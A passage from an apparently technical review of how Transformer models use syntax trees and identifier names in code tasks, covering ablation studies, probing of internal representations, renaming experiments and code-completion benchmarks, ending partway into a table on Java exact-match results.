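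Completion loses only 1.5 points in Python and 2.7 in JavaScript without structure, but this doesn't show that order is unimportant, because the decoder's mask already gives the network some information about it. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained decoders with no position encoding and found them competitive with standard ones. They could also recover each token's absolute position from the internal vectors. They conjecture that the network in effect counts how many earlier tokens each position can attend to. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) instead attributes the information to the similarity of neighbouring tokens' vectors. On either account, removing structure changes much less for completion than for misuse, where the encoder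 has no mask and receives its input as an unordered bag.

Removing types hurts completion most, by 12.6 points in Python. In the third line of `total_length`, the node before `len` is a `Call` with no value. A model that receives this node can predict that a function name comes next, whereas a model that receives only the values has `xs` and `m` as its latest items, and almost anything could follow them.

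### Syntax without names

Chirkova and Troshin also ran two broader tests of whether a Transformer can use syntax at all. The first compares a model given the full tree with one given only the values. The full-tree model does better on every task in both languages, by margins ranging from 1.5 points on JavaScript naming to 15 on JavaScript misuse. In one completion example, a program looks up a storage bucket and then checks whether the result is `None`. The full-tree model's first prediction for the next value is `create_bucket`, which is correct, while the values-only model predicts `bucket`, `get_bucket` and `settings`.

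The values-only input in this test has no `return`, equals sign or plus sign, because the tree stores them as types. A model trained on the source text would have them, so the gain from using the tree instead of plain text must be smaller than the gain measured here.

In the second test, the researchers anonymized the programs so that the model got syntax but no names. For example, `xs` became the same meaningless placeholder everywhere in the function. They then compared the model with a baseline that always gives the most common answer in the training data, which is "no bug" for misuse, `init` for Python function names and `exports` for JavaScript ones. The model beat this baseline on all three tasks.

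That is a low bar, and for misuse it is no bar at all, since a model that always answers "no bug" has a joint accuracy of zero. The ablations on anonymized programs are more informative:

| Anonymized input | Misuse, Python | Misuse, JS | Naming, Python | Naming, JS | Values, Python | Values, JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full tree | 81.71 | 78.47 | 25.26 | 13.66 | 58.76 | 60.82 |
| Without structure | 12.41 | 5.37 | 23.29 | 11.25 | 57.75 | 58.59 |
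| Without types | 58.55 | 43.53 | 12.50 | 8.10 | 41.26 | 42.91 |
| Without placeholders | 32.44 | 42.56 | 25.25 | 13.64 | – | – |

For misuse, real names and syntax can partly replace each other, so names matter most when the syntax is incomplete. When the network has the whole tree, anonymizing names does not lower the score in Python, and it raises the score in JavaScript because the models with real names treat rare ones as unknown. Without the order, anonymizing lowers the Python score from 26.81 to 12.41, and without types, it lowers the score from 71.55 to 58.55.

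### Does naming really ignore structure?

Function naming shows the opposite pattern. Removing the real names lowers the score by about ten points in both languages, while removing the order lowers it by about one. Chirkova and Troshin concluded that a Transformer "hardly utilizes syntactic structure" when it predicts function names. The 0.93-point drop from removing the order in Python is small but real, at four to five times the standard deviation.

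One reason for caution is that the bag still contains a lot of syntax. Its node types show that `total_length` has two calls, an addition and a return statement, and together with `len` that is nearly enough to guess the name. The anonymized results confirm that the types matter, because removing them halves the Python score from 25.26 to 12.50. What adds little is how the pieces fit together. Sometimes that decides everything, as in these two functions:

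```python
def f(x, y):
    if x > y:
        return x
    return y

def g(x, y):
    if x > y:
        return y
    return x
```

Two functions can contain the same tokens, apart from their hidden names, even though one returns the larger of two numbers and the other returns the smaller. A model that gets only the unordered tokens, without the syntax tree, has to give both functions the same name. Such pairs may be rare in real code.

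F1 also misses some of what structure could contribute, because the names are short and it ignores word order. With two-word names, getting one more word right raises a function's F1 by 50 points, so 0.93 points corresponds to one extra correct word in about 54 functions. Many names begin with common words such as `get`, which a model can often guess from the general kind of code. For example, the anonymized model predicted "get all" for a function that counts words in a dictionary. The real name was "get dictionary", so the prediction scored 50 points.

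An ablation also can't show that the full model ignores structure. A small drop means that a retrained model can make up for the missing part with what remains, but the full model may still use the order.

The strongest evidence for Chirkova and Troshin's conclusion is the last row of the anonymized table. The placeholders are meaningless, but they show where a variable recurs, and so how values move through the function. Removing them changes the naming score by 0.01 points in Python and 0.02 in JavaScript, so the models evidently named functions without following their variables.

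Other naming studies found larger effects. The Code Transformer, the model in *Language-Agnostic Representation Learning of Source Code from Structure and Context*, adds tree distances to a network that already has token order and syntactic types. Adding these distances raised F1 from 34.47 to 34.97 in Python, from 29.59 to 32.11 in JavaScript and from 50.34 to 52.22 in Java, but lowered it slightly in Ruby. In a Java test without the mechanism that copies words from the input, the version with only the tree scored 48.75, compared with 47.96 for the version with only the token sequence, and did better on longer names. The paper pools the words of all functions before computing F1, so long names count for more than in Chirkova and Troshin's average over functions.

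*code2vec* (2018), a naming model from before Transformers became standard, represents a function by pairs of values and the syntax-tree paths between them. Using both, it scored higher than the sum of its scores with values alone and with paths alone. The network seems to have needed the paths to relate one value to another because it lacked attention between all tokens.

For larger models there is a related test on code summarization. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2024), in *Analyzing the Performance of Large Language Models on Code Summarization*, deleted all keywords, operators and delimiters from Python functions. In a separate run they kept these and scrambled the function's name. The scores are BLEU:

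| Input | CodeT5 | CodeT5, retrained | PaLM 2 | Llama 2, 7B | Llama 2, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 17.66 | 17.66 | 19.23 | 22.36 | 22.41 |
| Scrambled function name | 11.59 | 14.80 | 18.72 | 20.09 | 21.25 |
| No keywords, operators or delimiters | 13.96 | 16.57 | 11.92 | 15.11 | 18.42 |

CodeT5, the small model, depended mostly on the function's name. The large models lost far more without the syntax, up to seven points, which suggests that they use it. But nobody retrained them on the stripped code, so part of the loss may come from the unfamiliar input. Retraining reduced CodeT5's loss from 3.7 points to 1.1.

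### What probes find inside trained models

To probe a trained model, a researcher freezes it, runs programs through it and collects each token's vector at some layer. The researcher then trains a small, usually linear classifier on these vectors to predict a property of the code, such as whether a variable is declared at that point. If the classifier works on new programs, the vectors contain that information in an accessible form.

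*What do pre-trained code models know about code?* (2021) applied the method to three code models, with the prediction of syntax-tree node types as one of four tasks. Troshin and Chirkova (2022), in *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes*, the same pair who ran the ablations, extended it to eight tasks, mostly on Java. Their models had between 60 and 400 million parameters and had already learned from large collections of code. With CodeT5, a linear probe made these errors:

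- 1.3% when predicting a token's path from the root of the tree, among the 15 commonest paths
- 1.4% when deciding whether a variable is declared at the point where the code uses it
- 4.6% when deciding whether a given variable is misused
- 16% when predicting whether and how data flows between two tokens
- 23% when separating correct from incorrect solutions to one programming-contest problem

On the last task, none of the models did much better than a simple word-counting classifier. Some other results match the ablations. CodeGPT2, a decoder, did worse on misuse than the encoder models, probably because each of its vectors draws only on the code to the left. In another test, the researchers hid parts of the code before running it through the models. Masking punctuation hurt performance most on almost every task, while masking keywords or anonymizing names usually made little difference.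 In source text, punctuation marks much of the structure that a tree stores explicitly.

*Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models* (2022) criticizes these tasks for covering only part of the syntax tree and no control flow. On some of the 15 tasks in *INSPECT* (2023), BERT, a model trained on ordinary text, was competitive with models trained on code, which is a reason to be careful with any good probing score.

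*A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* (Anand, Verma and colleagues, 2024) challenged both the method and the results of earlier studies. Those studies counted only attention weights above 0.3, which discards more than 99.5% of them. Many then chose the heads whose strong weights most often matched a syntactic relation. Such heads mostly attend to the next token, which is nearly always related to the current one. With a better-balanced threshold of 0.05, attention covered only 30–40% of syntactic relations and about half of data-flow relations. The missing relations mainly linked names to keywords or punctuation. In one example, `if` attends to the operator `is` but not to the variable being tested.

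Anand and colleagues studied the models' internal vectors with DirectProbe, which groups the vectors into clusters instead of training a classifier. It usually needed more clusters than there were answers, which they took as evidence that the models store these relations in a form that a linear probe can miss. They then tested whether the vectors encode how far apart a keyword and a name are in the tree. In `if a:` the distance is 2, and in `if a == b:` it is 3. CodeT5's vectors gave the right answer for 78% of pairs at distance 2 but only 48% at distance 6. A related model with two billion parameters scored 64% and 51% at the same distances.

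The weak link between keywords and names fits the naming ablation, where the arrangement of the pieces added little. Anand and colleagues suggested that this weak link could be a fundamental limit of Transformers on code. Their data make this doubtful, because the larger models had weaker probing results but wrote better code. They attributed the good benchmark scores to memorized code. If such a limit exists, it hasn't stopped Transformers from doing much harder programming work since then.

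Training for a particular task changes what a probe can find. Troshin and Chirkova adapted PLBART to five tasks. It lost the most information about code when trained to classify programs, and almost none when trained to translate them from Python to Java. Wu, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code*, found that in one case training led to a gain, with their Transformer encoding short tree distances better after it was trained to infer data types. A state space model, which uses long learned filters in place of attention, lost syntactic information in the same training and did worse on the task. Like the ablations, these results suggest that how much syntax a Transformer uses depends on how much it helps with the task.

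Studies disagree about which layers syntax is easiest to recover from. Troshin and Chirkova got the best results from the middle layers. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) found syntax easier to recover from the early and late layers, while the middle layers represented programs in a way that depended less on names and on the programming language.

### Readable information and used information

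With enough training data, a probe can learn a task even if the model contributes little. Gorgone and Carcassi (2026) control for this in *TypeProbe* by training a second probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy from the real probe's. Their "types" are data types, such as integer or string, not syntax tree node types. They gave two code models, with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, a call with the function missing and two candidate functions, only one of which accepts the argument.

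With eight data types, the highest possible score after the subtraction is 87.5. On Python without type annotations, the probes scored 84 and 85 at predicting the argument's type. They scored only 12 and 4 out of a possible 50 at predicting which of the two functions the call needed, even though this follows from the argument's type. Misleading variable names, such as an integer with "string" in its name, lowered the 7-billion model's argument-type score from 84 to 61. Gorgone and Carcassi state that their probes can't prove that a model uses this information when it writes code.

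Testing whether a model uses the information in its vectors requires changing them and observing what the model does. Vasson, Ognev and colleagues tried this on recent Gemma models in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026), looking at variable roles such as a running total or the best value so far. Across five models, including Llama and Qwen, linear probes distinguished variables with a given role from similar variables without it far better than tests based on names or surrounding characters. Giving the variable a neutral name lowered the probes' score by less than two points.

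The probes were less reliable when the researchers edited the code so that the variable lost its role. The probes scored the original higher than the edited version in 81–88% of pairs, but still classified about 70% of the edited versions as having the role.

As the model wrote code, Vasson and colleagues then removed the directions in its vectors that they had linked to a role. In the largest model this made the role disappear from 131 of 187 solutions, but only 15 of the 187 both lost the role and passed the tests. Removing random directions worked about as well, with no statistically clear difference.

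## Identifier names and vocabulary

In ablations by Chirkova and Troshin, replacing real identifier names with placeholders raised the score on Python completion from 54.59 to 58.76 but lowered it on function naming from 35.73 to 25.26. This is mostly because of how these models store words.

### Names outside the word list

The models in the 2021 comparison use a list of words fixed before training. The network stores a vector for every word on the list and computes a probability for each one when it predicts a value, so a longer list takes more memory and time. Chirkova and Troshin allowed at most 50,000 values for misuse and naming and 100,000 for completion. They replaced all other values, about a quarter of the total, with a single "unknown" marker.

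Programmers keep inventing names, so code contains many rare words. Karampatsis, Babii and colleagues (2020), in *Big Code != Big Vocabulary*, counted 11.6 million different words in 13,362 Java projects, and 83% of those words occurred ten times or fewer. Of the different words in new projects, 42% were not among those 11.6 million, and 79% were not among the 75,000 most common.

A model can't predict a word outside its vocabulary, so with a quarter of the answers unknown, its completion MRR can't rise above about 75. A model trained on placeholders instead of real names can predict any name that has already appeared in the code. In one of Chirkova and Troshin's examples, a programmer stores the program's arguments in a variable misspelled as `argmnents` and then types `print(`. The placeholder model ranks the misspelled variable first because the program has just assigned it. The model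 trained on real names doesn't have `argmnents` in its vocabulary, so it suggests strings that programs often print, such as `Usage:`. The placeholder model also trains twice as fast because it has fewer words to choose from.

In function naming, the model has to predict English words, and variable names often hint at them. One test function, named "count lines", opens a file and returns the number of lines. The model that sees real variable names predicts "read file", while the model that sees placeholders predicts only "read".

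### Combining real names and placeholders

The two kinds of model fail in different places, so Chirkova and Troshin combined them in an ensemble, which averages the probabilities of separately trained models. The scores are joint accuracy, F1 and MRR for values:

| Models in the ensemble | Misuse, Python | Misuse, JS | Naming, Python | Naming, JS | Values, Python | Values, JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
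| Two with real names | 82.80 | 77.25 | 35.61 | 24.53 | 56.35 | 65.68 |
| Two with placeholders | 82.57 | 79.65 | 25.46 | 13.19 | 59.29 | 61.42 |
| One of each | 86.72 | 82.29 | 32.15 | 19.33 | 61.84 | 68.33 |

The mixed pair is clearly best on variable misuse and code completion. On function naming, it does worse than a pair of models that both use real names, because the placeholder model adds little.

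A single model can also get both benefits. Chirkova and Troshin (2020), in *A Simple Approach for Handling Out-of-Vocabulary Identifiers in Deep Learning*, keep the common names and replace only the rare ones with placeholders, numbered in order of appearance. The numbering starts again in every function. Here is their example of a buggy line, in which the program should read from `myfp`, the open file, and not from `myfnm`, the file's name:

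```
original            with open(myfnm) as myfp: data = myfnm.read()
unknown marker      with open(UNKNOWN) as UNKNOWN: data = UNKNOWN.read()
all placeholders    with VAR1(VAR2) as VAR3: VAR4 = VAR2.VAR5()
rare names only     with open(VAR1) as VAR2: data = VAR1.read()
```

With the unknown marker, the buggy line and the corrected line are identical, so no model could find the bug. With placeholders for everything, the model can tell the variables apart but no longer sees the names `open` and `read`. The last version keeps those names and still distinguishes the variables, and the bug is visible as `VAR1` where `VAR2` should be.

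The method changes only the input data and needs no change to the network. These are the results for the best list size in each case:

| Method | Misuse, Python | Misuse, JS | Values, Python | Values, JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown marker | 81.42 | 76.33 | 55.07 | 63.90 |
| All placeholders | 81.93 | 78.80 | 58.61 | 60.77 |
| Rare names only | 87.72 | 83.05 | 65.25 | 70.05 |

The single model beats the mixed ensemble in all four columns, with about half as much training. It also needs few real names. With only the 20 most common names and placeholders for the rest, it scored 84.08 on Python misuse, higher than the standard model scored with 50,000 names. Giving the standard model all 622,000 names lowered its score to 80.16. Training updates a rare name's vector only a few times, so the vector stays close to its random starting point. Placeholders occur thousands of times, so their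 vectors are updated much more often.

For completion, there was already a strong alternative, a pointer that copies a name from earlier in the code. At each step the network computes a number g between 0 and 1, which decides how much to trust its word list and how much to trust copying:

```
P(name) = g × P_list(name) + (1 − g) × Σ P_copy(j) over positions j that hold the name
```

At its best, the pointer did as well as the placeholders, scoring 65.09 in Python and 70.05 in JavaScript. The placeholders did better with small vocabularies and are easier to implement. Unlike the pointer, they also help the model distinguish rare names in its input.

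Placeholders have drawbacks too. A model can't predict a rare name the first time it appears, and the researchers scored those cases as zero. They also had to plant each bug before numbering the names. Otherwise, a planted bug could have made `VAR3` appear before `VAR2`, which never happens in a clean function, and the model could have learned to detect bugs from the order of the numbers.

The numbers still have some influence, since `VAR1` and `VAR2` have different vectors. Numbering the variables at random instead of in order lowered the best Python misuse score by about a point. *Names Don't Matter* (2026) describes a Transformer without this dependence. It processes the input in parallel streams, one for each interchangeable name, using the same weights in every stream, and combines the streams only by averaging. Renaming the variables only reorders the streams, so the prediction provably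 stays the same except that its variables are renamed in the same way.

### Subtokens and byte-pair encoding

A model can write names it has never seen if it builds them from pieces. The simplest way is to split every name at underscores and capital letters, as the naming task does with its answers. In the Java collection of Karampatsis and colleagues, this reduced the vocabulary from 11.6 million words to 1.27 million, but the smaller vocabulary still lacked 8% of the distinct words in new projects.

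Byte-pair encoding (BPE) learns the pieces from data instead. It starts with single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often, joins it into a new piece, and repeats this a chosen number of times. Suppose the training code contains only `len` five times, `length` three times and `end` once. A dot marks the end of a word:

```
                  5 times     3 times          once
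start             l e n .     l e n g t h .    e n d .
join e and n      l en .      l en g t h .     en d .
join l and en     len .       len g t h .      en d .
join len and .    len.        len g t h .      en d .
```

At the start, `e` and `n` appear side by side nine times and `l` and `e` eight times, so the algorithm joins `e` and `n` first. After three joins, the vocabulary has 11 entries, made up of the eight original symbols and the three new pieces. To split a new word, the algorithm applies the same joins in the same order. The unseen word `lend` becomes `len`, `d` and the end mark. Common words become single pieces and rare words are split into several, but any word made of known characters can be represented.

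With 10,000 joins, Karampatsis and colleagues had no unknown words left, but the text was 37% longer than with whole words, so a Transformer would compute nearly twice as many attention scores. The pieces don't always match the ones a person would choose. `DefaultMutableTreeNode` became `Default`, `M`, `ut`, `able`, `Tre`, `e` and `Node` with 1,000 joins, and `Default`, `Mutable` and `TreeNode` with 5,000.

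They then compared BPE with a fixed word list in a small recurrent network, not a Transformer. When they trained on some projects and tested on others, BPE made little difference. Completion MRR rose from 62.28 to 63.75 in Java and barely changed in Python (81.73 to 81.66). The gain was much larger when the model could keep learning from each new project after making its predictions there. In Java, BPE then raised MRR from 71.01 to 77.02 and, for names alone, the share of correct first guesses from 31% to 45%. A likely reason is that a model with BPE can learn a project's own names, whereas a model with a fixed list treats them all as unknown.

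BPE also made it practical to train on the whole collection, which raised the Java score on unfamiliar projects to 70.84. A larger network raised it to 75.81. Both gains are larger than the gain from BPE itself.

Each way of placing subtokens in a syntax tree has a drawback. If both subtokens of `total_length` take the position of their node, the path between them has length zero, so tree relative attention can't distinguish `total_length` from `length_total`. Putting the subtokens in a chain below the node keeps their order but lengthens paths in the tree. Averaging their vectors leaves the tree unchanged but loses the order, and according to Chirkova and Troshin it improves only slightly on using whole words. A Transformer that processes code as plain text avoids these problems, which is one practical reason why large code models use subtokens and leave out the tree.

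### Names as evidence of purpose

Subtokens allow a model to represent any name, but they don't determine how much it should rely on names. That depends on the task:

```python
def f(a):
    return a * 1.2
```

If a function that multiplies its input by 1.2 is named `price_with_tax`, only the name reveals its purpose, so a model asked to describe the function is right to use the name. The function returns 12.0 for an input of 10 whatever it is called, so a model asked for the output shouldn't need the name. Renaming identifiers consistently leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, so researchers can use it to test how much a model relies on names in each task.

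In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) tested how renaming identifiers affects models' summaries of Python classes from ClassEval, a collection with long, descriptive names. GPT-4o recognised one class as a Minesweeper game, but after renaming it only described line by line how the code updates a grid. Its score for summaries of whole classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, and three other models lost between 11 and 20 points. On solutions to programming contest problems from LiveCodeBench, where the typical variable name has two characters, no model lost more than six points and one gained slightly.

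Much of the loss on ClassEval comes from information that was missing. The scoring also matters, because GPT-4o judged each summary against a reference description. An accurate account of the grid updates would get a low score if it never mentioned the game.

Recognising an algorithm is an intermediate case, since the structure is enough in principle but names help. Neumüller, Boll and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance*, asked three models from 2024 whether Java methods from real projects implement one of seven algorithms, such as bubble sort. Then they gave all identifiers random names:

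| Model | Precision | Precision, random names | Recall | Recall, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Recall fell by four to five points for GPT-4o mini and Mixtral. The paper's text says it fell for all three models, but its own table shows a rise for Llama. Precision rose for every model, probably because a method called `sort` that doesn't implement bubble sort no longer caused a false alarm. The models evidently used names, sometimes too much, but still found at least 84% of the implementations without them.

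### Missing names and misleading names

A wrong name usually does more harm than a meaningless one. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, showed models a program with two descriptions and asked which one fitted. The wrong description belonged to a second program. In one version of the test, the first program also received its names from the second:

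| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Names from the other program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92.84% | 81.35% | 52.39% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.63% | 98.63% | 73.27% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 98.98% | 98.63% | 78.66% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.98% | 98.98% | 76.11% |

Three of the four models performed adequately without meaningful names, but misleading names impaired them. The same was true in code completion, where DeepSeek-Coder-V2 correctly finished 86% of partly written functions when the code kept its original names, 89% when placeholders replaced them, and 57% when names from another program replaced them.

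Shen and colleagues also ran a control on 317 variables whose data type follows from nearby code, such as a variable that receives a list, renaming only the variable being tested. Accuracy changed by −3.2 to +2.2 points, and neither placeholders nor misleading names had a statistically significant effect compared with the original names. So these models did not simply infer the type from the name. However, this test is milder than the others because all the other names in the program were unchanged.

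### Predicting what a program does

When the task is to predict a program's output, names should make no difference at all. Le and colleagues tested this on 37 complex classes from ClassEval and 96 contest solutions from LiveCodeBench, running each five times. They renamed the identifiers in four ways: as numbered placeholders, as strings of look-alike characters such as `l` and `1`, as medical terms, and as misleading names, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers. These are the percentages of correct first answers:

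| Model and collection | Original | Placeholders | Look-alikes | Medical | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ClassEval | 76.6 | 70.2 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B, ClassEval | 92.6 | 86.4 | 87.3 | 88.2 | 83.7 |
| DeepSeek V3, ClassEval | 90.0 | 85.5 | 69.3 | 89.8 | 88.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, ClassEval | 81.1 | 83.4 | 72.0 | 79.9 | 80.8 |
| GPT-4o, LiveCodeBench | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
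| Qwen3-Coder 480B, LiveCodeBench | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3, LiveCodeBench | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, LiveCodeBench | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

Almost every score fell, but a single program accounts for 2.7 points on ClassEval, so the smaller drops there mean little. On LiveCodeBench, look-alike names lowered all four models' scores more than any other kind of name, including misleading ones. Part of the drop may therefore come from difficulty telling similar strings apart rather than from the loss of meaning.

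Le and colleagues suspected that familiar names help a model recall answers from its training data. They gave the same programs new inputs, chosen so that the correct output would differ from the published one, and counted how often a model still gave the published output. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did this 13 times with the original names, five times with look-alike names and twice with misleading names. The counts for Llama 4 Maverick were nine, five and three. This is good evidence that names can act as cues for memorized answers. But memorization can't be the only reason that renaming hurts performance, because DeepSeek V3 never gave a published output on LiveCodeBench and still lost 7.5 points with look-alike names.

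A name can also lead a model to rely on general knowledge instead of following the code. In an example from *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026), a model works out the output of a method called `binomialCoefficient` from the mathematical formula. The answer is correct because the method has no bug; if it had one, the formula would have given the wrong output.

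Newer models differ widely in how much renaming variables lowers their scores. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) reports results for CruxEval, a test in which models predict the output of short Python functions. With renamed variables, GPT-5.2's score fell from 99.24% to 75.75%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell only from 99.24% to 98.37%. The much smaller GPT-5 Nano's fell from 97.20% to 93.88%. Gemini's result shows that large models don't have to depend heavily on names. A different kind of rewriting lowered GPT-5.2's score to 76.40%, so it may have relied on the familiar look of the test programs more than on names in particular.

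Misleading names can hurt people's performance too. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) compared small open models with 50 computer science students at predicting program outputs. The best model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 63.8% with the original names, 64.2% with meaningless ones and 51.8% with misleading ones. The students scored 40.5%, 38.7% and 38.0%. Beginners and intermediate programmers did worse with misleading names, but the most experienced students improved from 40.5% to 55.6%. That improvement could easily be chance, because the study had only 20 tasks and split the students into three groups.

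### Wrong names in rewritten code

A model may understand what a variable does and still write the wrong name for it. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) studied this in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, using a JavaScript physics simulation with wrong names, such as `attraction` for a force that pushes objects apart. An obfuscator, a tool that makes code hard to read, encoded the names and scrambled the program's structure. Claude then had to restore readable code.

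The model kept the wrong names in all eight standard runs and in all five runs with a second program, a pathfinding algorithm. Guzmán Lorenzo checked 17 of the physics runs for mismatches between names and descriptions, and in 15 of them the model wrote the wrong name in the code and a correct description in a comment or the surrounding text. Telling the model to check each name against the mathematics did not help. When asked to write an implementation from scratch instead, the model still used `attraction` in one run out of five, and it used correct names in the pathfinding program every time.

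Keeping the names was a reasonable way to interpret the first task, because restoring code normally means recovering the original names. The model also corrected wrong names when the code was readable from the start, although Guzmán Lorenzo tried this only in single runs. The result also depended on which wrong names were used. The model kept even `combustion`, which has nothing to do with repulsion, in all five runs. But when every name came from engineering, it replaced them all with correct ones, possibly because the whole set belonged to another subject.

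The study covers two programs, and its only author also designed the tests and judged the comments, knowing which names were wrong. The result still matters to anyone who uses a model to clean up unfamiliar code, because a later reader may trust the names. A second check by a model may not be enough. Guzmán Lorenzo gave the restored code to a fresh copy of Opus 4.6 and asked it to verify every name. It noticed the wrong names in two of three runs but did not fully correct the code in any of them.

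## Evidence on code completion

Most of the difficulty in code completion comes from predicting names. *CodeFill* (Izadi, Gismondi and Gousios, 2022) reports a completion model with an MRR of 98 on keywords and punctuation but only 56 on identifiers. Completion scores therefore depend heavily on which tokens a test counts. The same model scored 82 on all tokens and 70 on names and constants alone.

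### Older systems against Transformers

Kim and colleagues compared six models at predicting the next piece of a Python program. Three were older designs:

- SeqRNN is a recurrent network that receives the source tokens.
- Deep3 is a decision tree with no neural network. It follows learned paths through the syntax tree from the gap, records the nodes on the way, and looks up which values followed the same record in its training data.
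- Code2Seq is a neural network originally built for function naming. It represents a program by the paths between pairs of leaves in the tree, up to 200 of them for each prediction.

The other three were six-layer Transformers with a vocabulary of 100,000 words. SeqTrans receives the source tokens. PathTrans receives only the leaves of the tree, which hold the names and constants, and adds to each leaf's vector a summary of its path up to the root. TravTrans receives the whole tree, flattened depth-first.

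TravTrans and the older systems don't all answer the same question, so the paper compares them in two groups. After `m = len(`, a token model predicts `ys` directly, but TravTrans has to predict `NameLoad` first and `ys` second. Deep3 and Code2Seq start from the position of the missing leaf, and so already have the types above it. To compare TravTrans with them, the researchers gave it the correct `NameLoad` and scored only the value. To compare it with the token models, they made it predict both and scored the most probable pair. These are the MRR scores on 50,000 public files from Python150k and on 5,000 files from Facebook's internal code:

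| Model | Compared on | Public code | Facebook code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqRNN | Next token | 36.6 | 23.8 |
| SeqTrans | Next token | 50.1 | 36.5 |
| TravTrans | Next token | 54.9 | 40.7 |
| Deep3 | Next leaf | 43.9 | 31.6 |
| Code2Seq | Next leaf | 43.6 | 31.0 |
| PathTrans | Next leaf | 55.1 | 40.8 |
| TravTrans | Next leaf | 58.0 | 43.9 |

TravTrans beat the recurrent network by 18.3 points, the decision tree by 14.1 and Code2Seq by 14.4. Replacing the recurrent network with a Transformer that also processes plain tokens accounts for 13.5 of the 18.3 points, and adding the syntax tree accounts for the other 4.8. The 4.8 points may overstate the benefit of syntax, because the tree format can provide hints.

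The syntax tree helped most with variable and module names, where MRR rose from 54.1 to 62.7. For function parameter names, MRR fell slightly, from 66.2 with tokens to 64.8 with the tree. When Kim and colleagues removed the paths from PathTrans and kept only the leaves, its score fell from 55.1 to 41.9. Chirkova and Troshin saw a drop of similar size in code completion when they removed node types.

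TravTrans also predicted node types better than Deep3 overall, with an MRR of 87.3 against 81.9. It did much worse on dictionaries, scoring 15.0 against 66.3 in the paper's table, although the text says it did better for every kind of node.

The transformers took somewhat longer to train than the recurrent network. TravTrans took 11 hours on four GPUs and SeqRNN took 7. Code2Seq took 35 hours because it needs a new set of paths for each prediction.

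The models were trained only on public code, and all of them scored 12 to 14 points lower on Facebook's files. Their ranking stayed the same, and most of the gap between old and new designs remained. The drop is probably due to the fixed vocabulary, which lacks the company's own names. TravTrans's score for variable and module names fell from 66.6 to 50.7, while its score for numeric constants, which are much the same everywhere, fell only from 63.5 to 61.5.

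### Learning types and statements as extra tasks

A model can also learn syntax through its training tasks. Liu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *A Self-Attentional Neural Architecture for Code Completion with Multi-Task Learning*, trained one network to predict both the type and the value of the next node. Each constrains the other, since a node of type `Num` must have a number as its value. On Python, the network got 87% of types and 73% of values right. If the 73% includes nodes without a value, it is easier to reach than a score for names alone.

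CodeFill trains three Transformers together. One predicts the next name or symbol, one predicts the next type, and one writes the rest of the statement. A penalty during training keeps their weights similar, so each can benefit from what the others learn. For the line `m = len(ys)`, the type model processes something like `LOCAL_VARIABLE = FUNCTION_NAME(LOCAL_VARIABLE)`. After the prediction, a fixed rule raises the probability of names that the programmer declared nearby. For example, it multiplies the probability of a variable from the same function by 1.625.

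Izadi and colleagues trained CodeFill and its competitors on more than 400 million lines of Python and removed duplicate files. GPT-C is a Microsoft model that treats code as text, which they had to rebuild because its code isn't public. The last column covers points where an editor would normally offer help, such as after a dot or after `return`. The scores are MRR:

| Model | Any token | Names and constants | After a dot, `return` etc. |
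|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-C, rebuilt | 80.0 | 63.0 | 67.8 |
| Kim and colleagues' best model | 79.4 | 63.8 | 66.2 |
| CodeFill | 81.7 | 69.5 | 70.9 |

With this much data, the tree model and the text model perform almost equally well, and each is better in some cases. CodeFill outperforms both, but it has 258 million parameters, while they have about 120 million each. It is also the only one of the three with the rule that favours nearby names, so its lead on names can't come entirely from learning types.

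In the paper's ablation, a model trained only on values scored 78.2. Adding types raised the score to 79.5, and adding whole statements raised it to 81.7, so training on longer pieces of code helped more than training on syntax.

For statements with four missing tokens, the researchers used ROUGE-L, which measures the longest series of tokens that the prediction and the answer share in the same order. CodeFill scored about 64, GPT-C 59.2 and the tree model 52.4. The paper concludes that more than two out of three such completions will be correct, but this doesn't follow from the scores, because a wrong prediction with three of its four tokens right still scores 75.

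### Longer gaps

Exact match is a stricter measure. In *An Empirical Study on the Usage of Transformer Models for Code Completion*, Ciniselli, Cooper and colleagues (2021) hid three kinds of code in Java methods and counted how often a model restored the code exactly. The first was the end of a line, up to ten tokens. The second was one construct, either the condition of an `if` or a loop, the arguments of a call, or the exception that a `catch` handles. The third was a whole block of one or two statements, such as the body of a loop. The models received the rest of the method on both sides of the gap.

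The best model was a small version of T5, with 60 million parameters. It had first learned to fill random gaps in other Java code and then trained on all three kinds of gap at once. The researchers compared it with RoBERTa, a Transformer that has only an encoder, and with an n-gram model, which predicts each token from counts of what followed the last few tokens in its training data. These are the exact matches, in percent, on general Java code and on Android apps:

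| Hidden code | T5, Java | T5, Android | RoBERTa, Java | RoBERTa, Android | n-gram, Java | n-gram, Android |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
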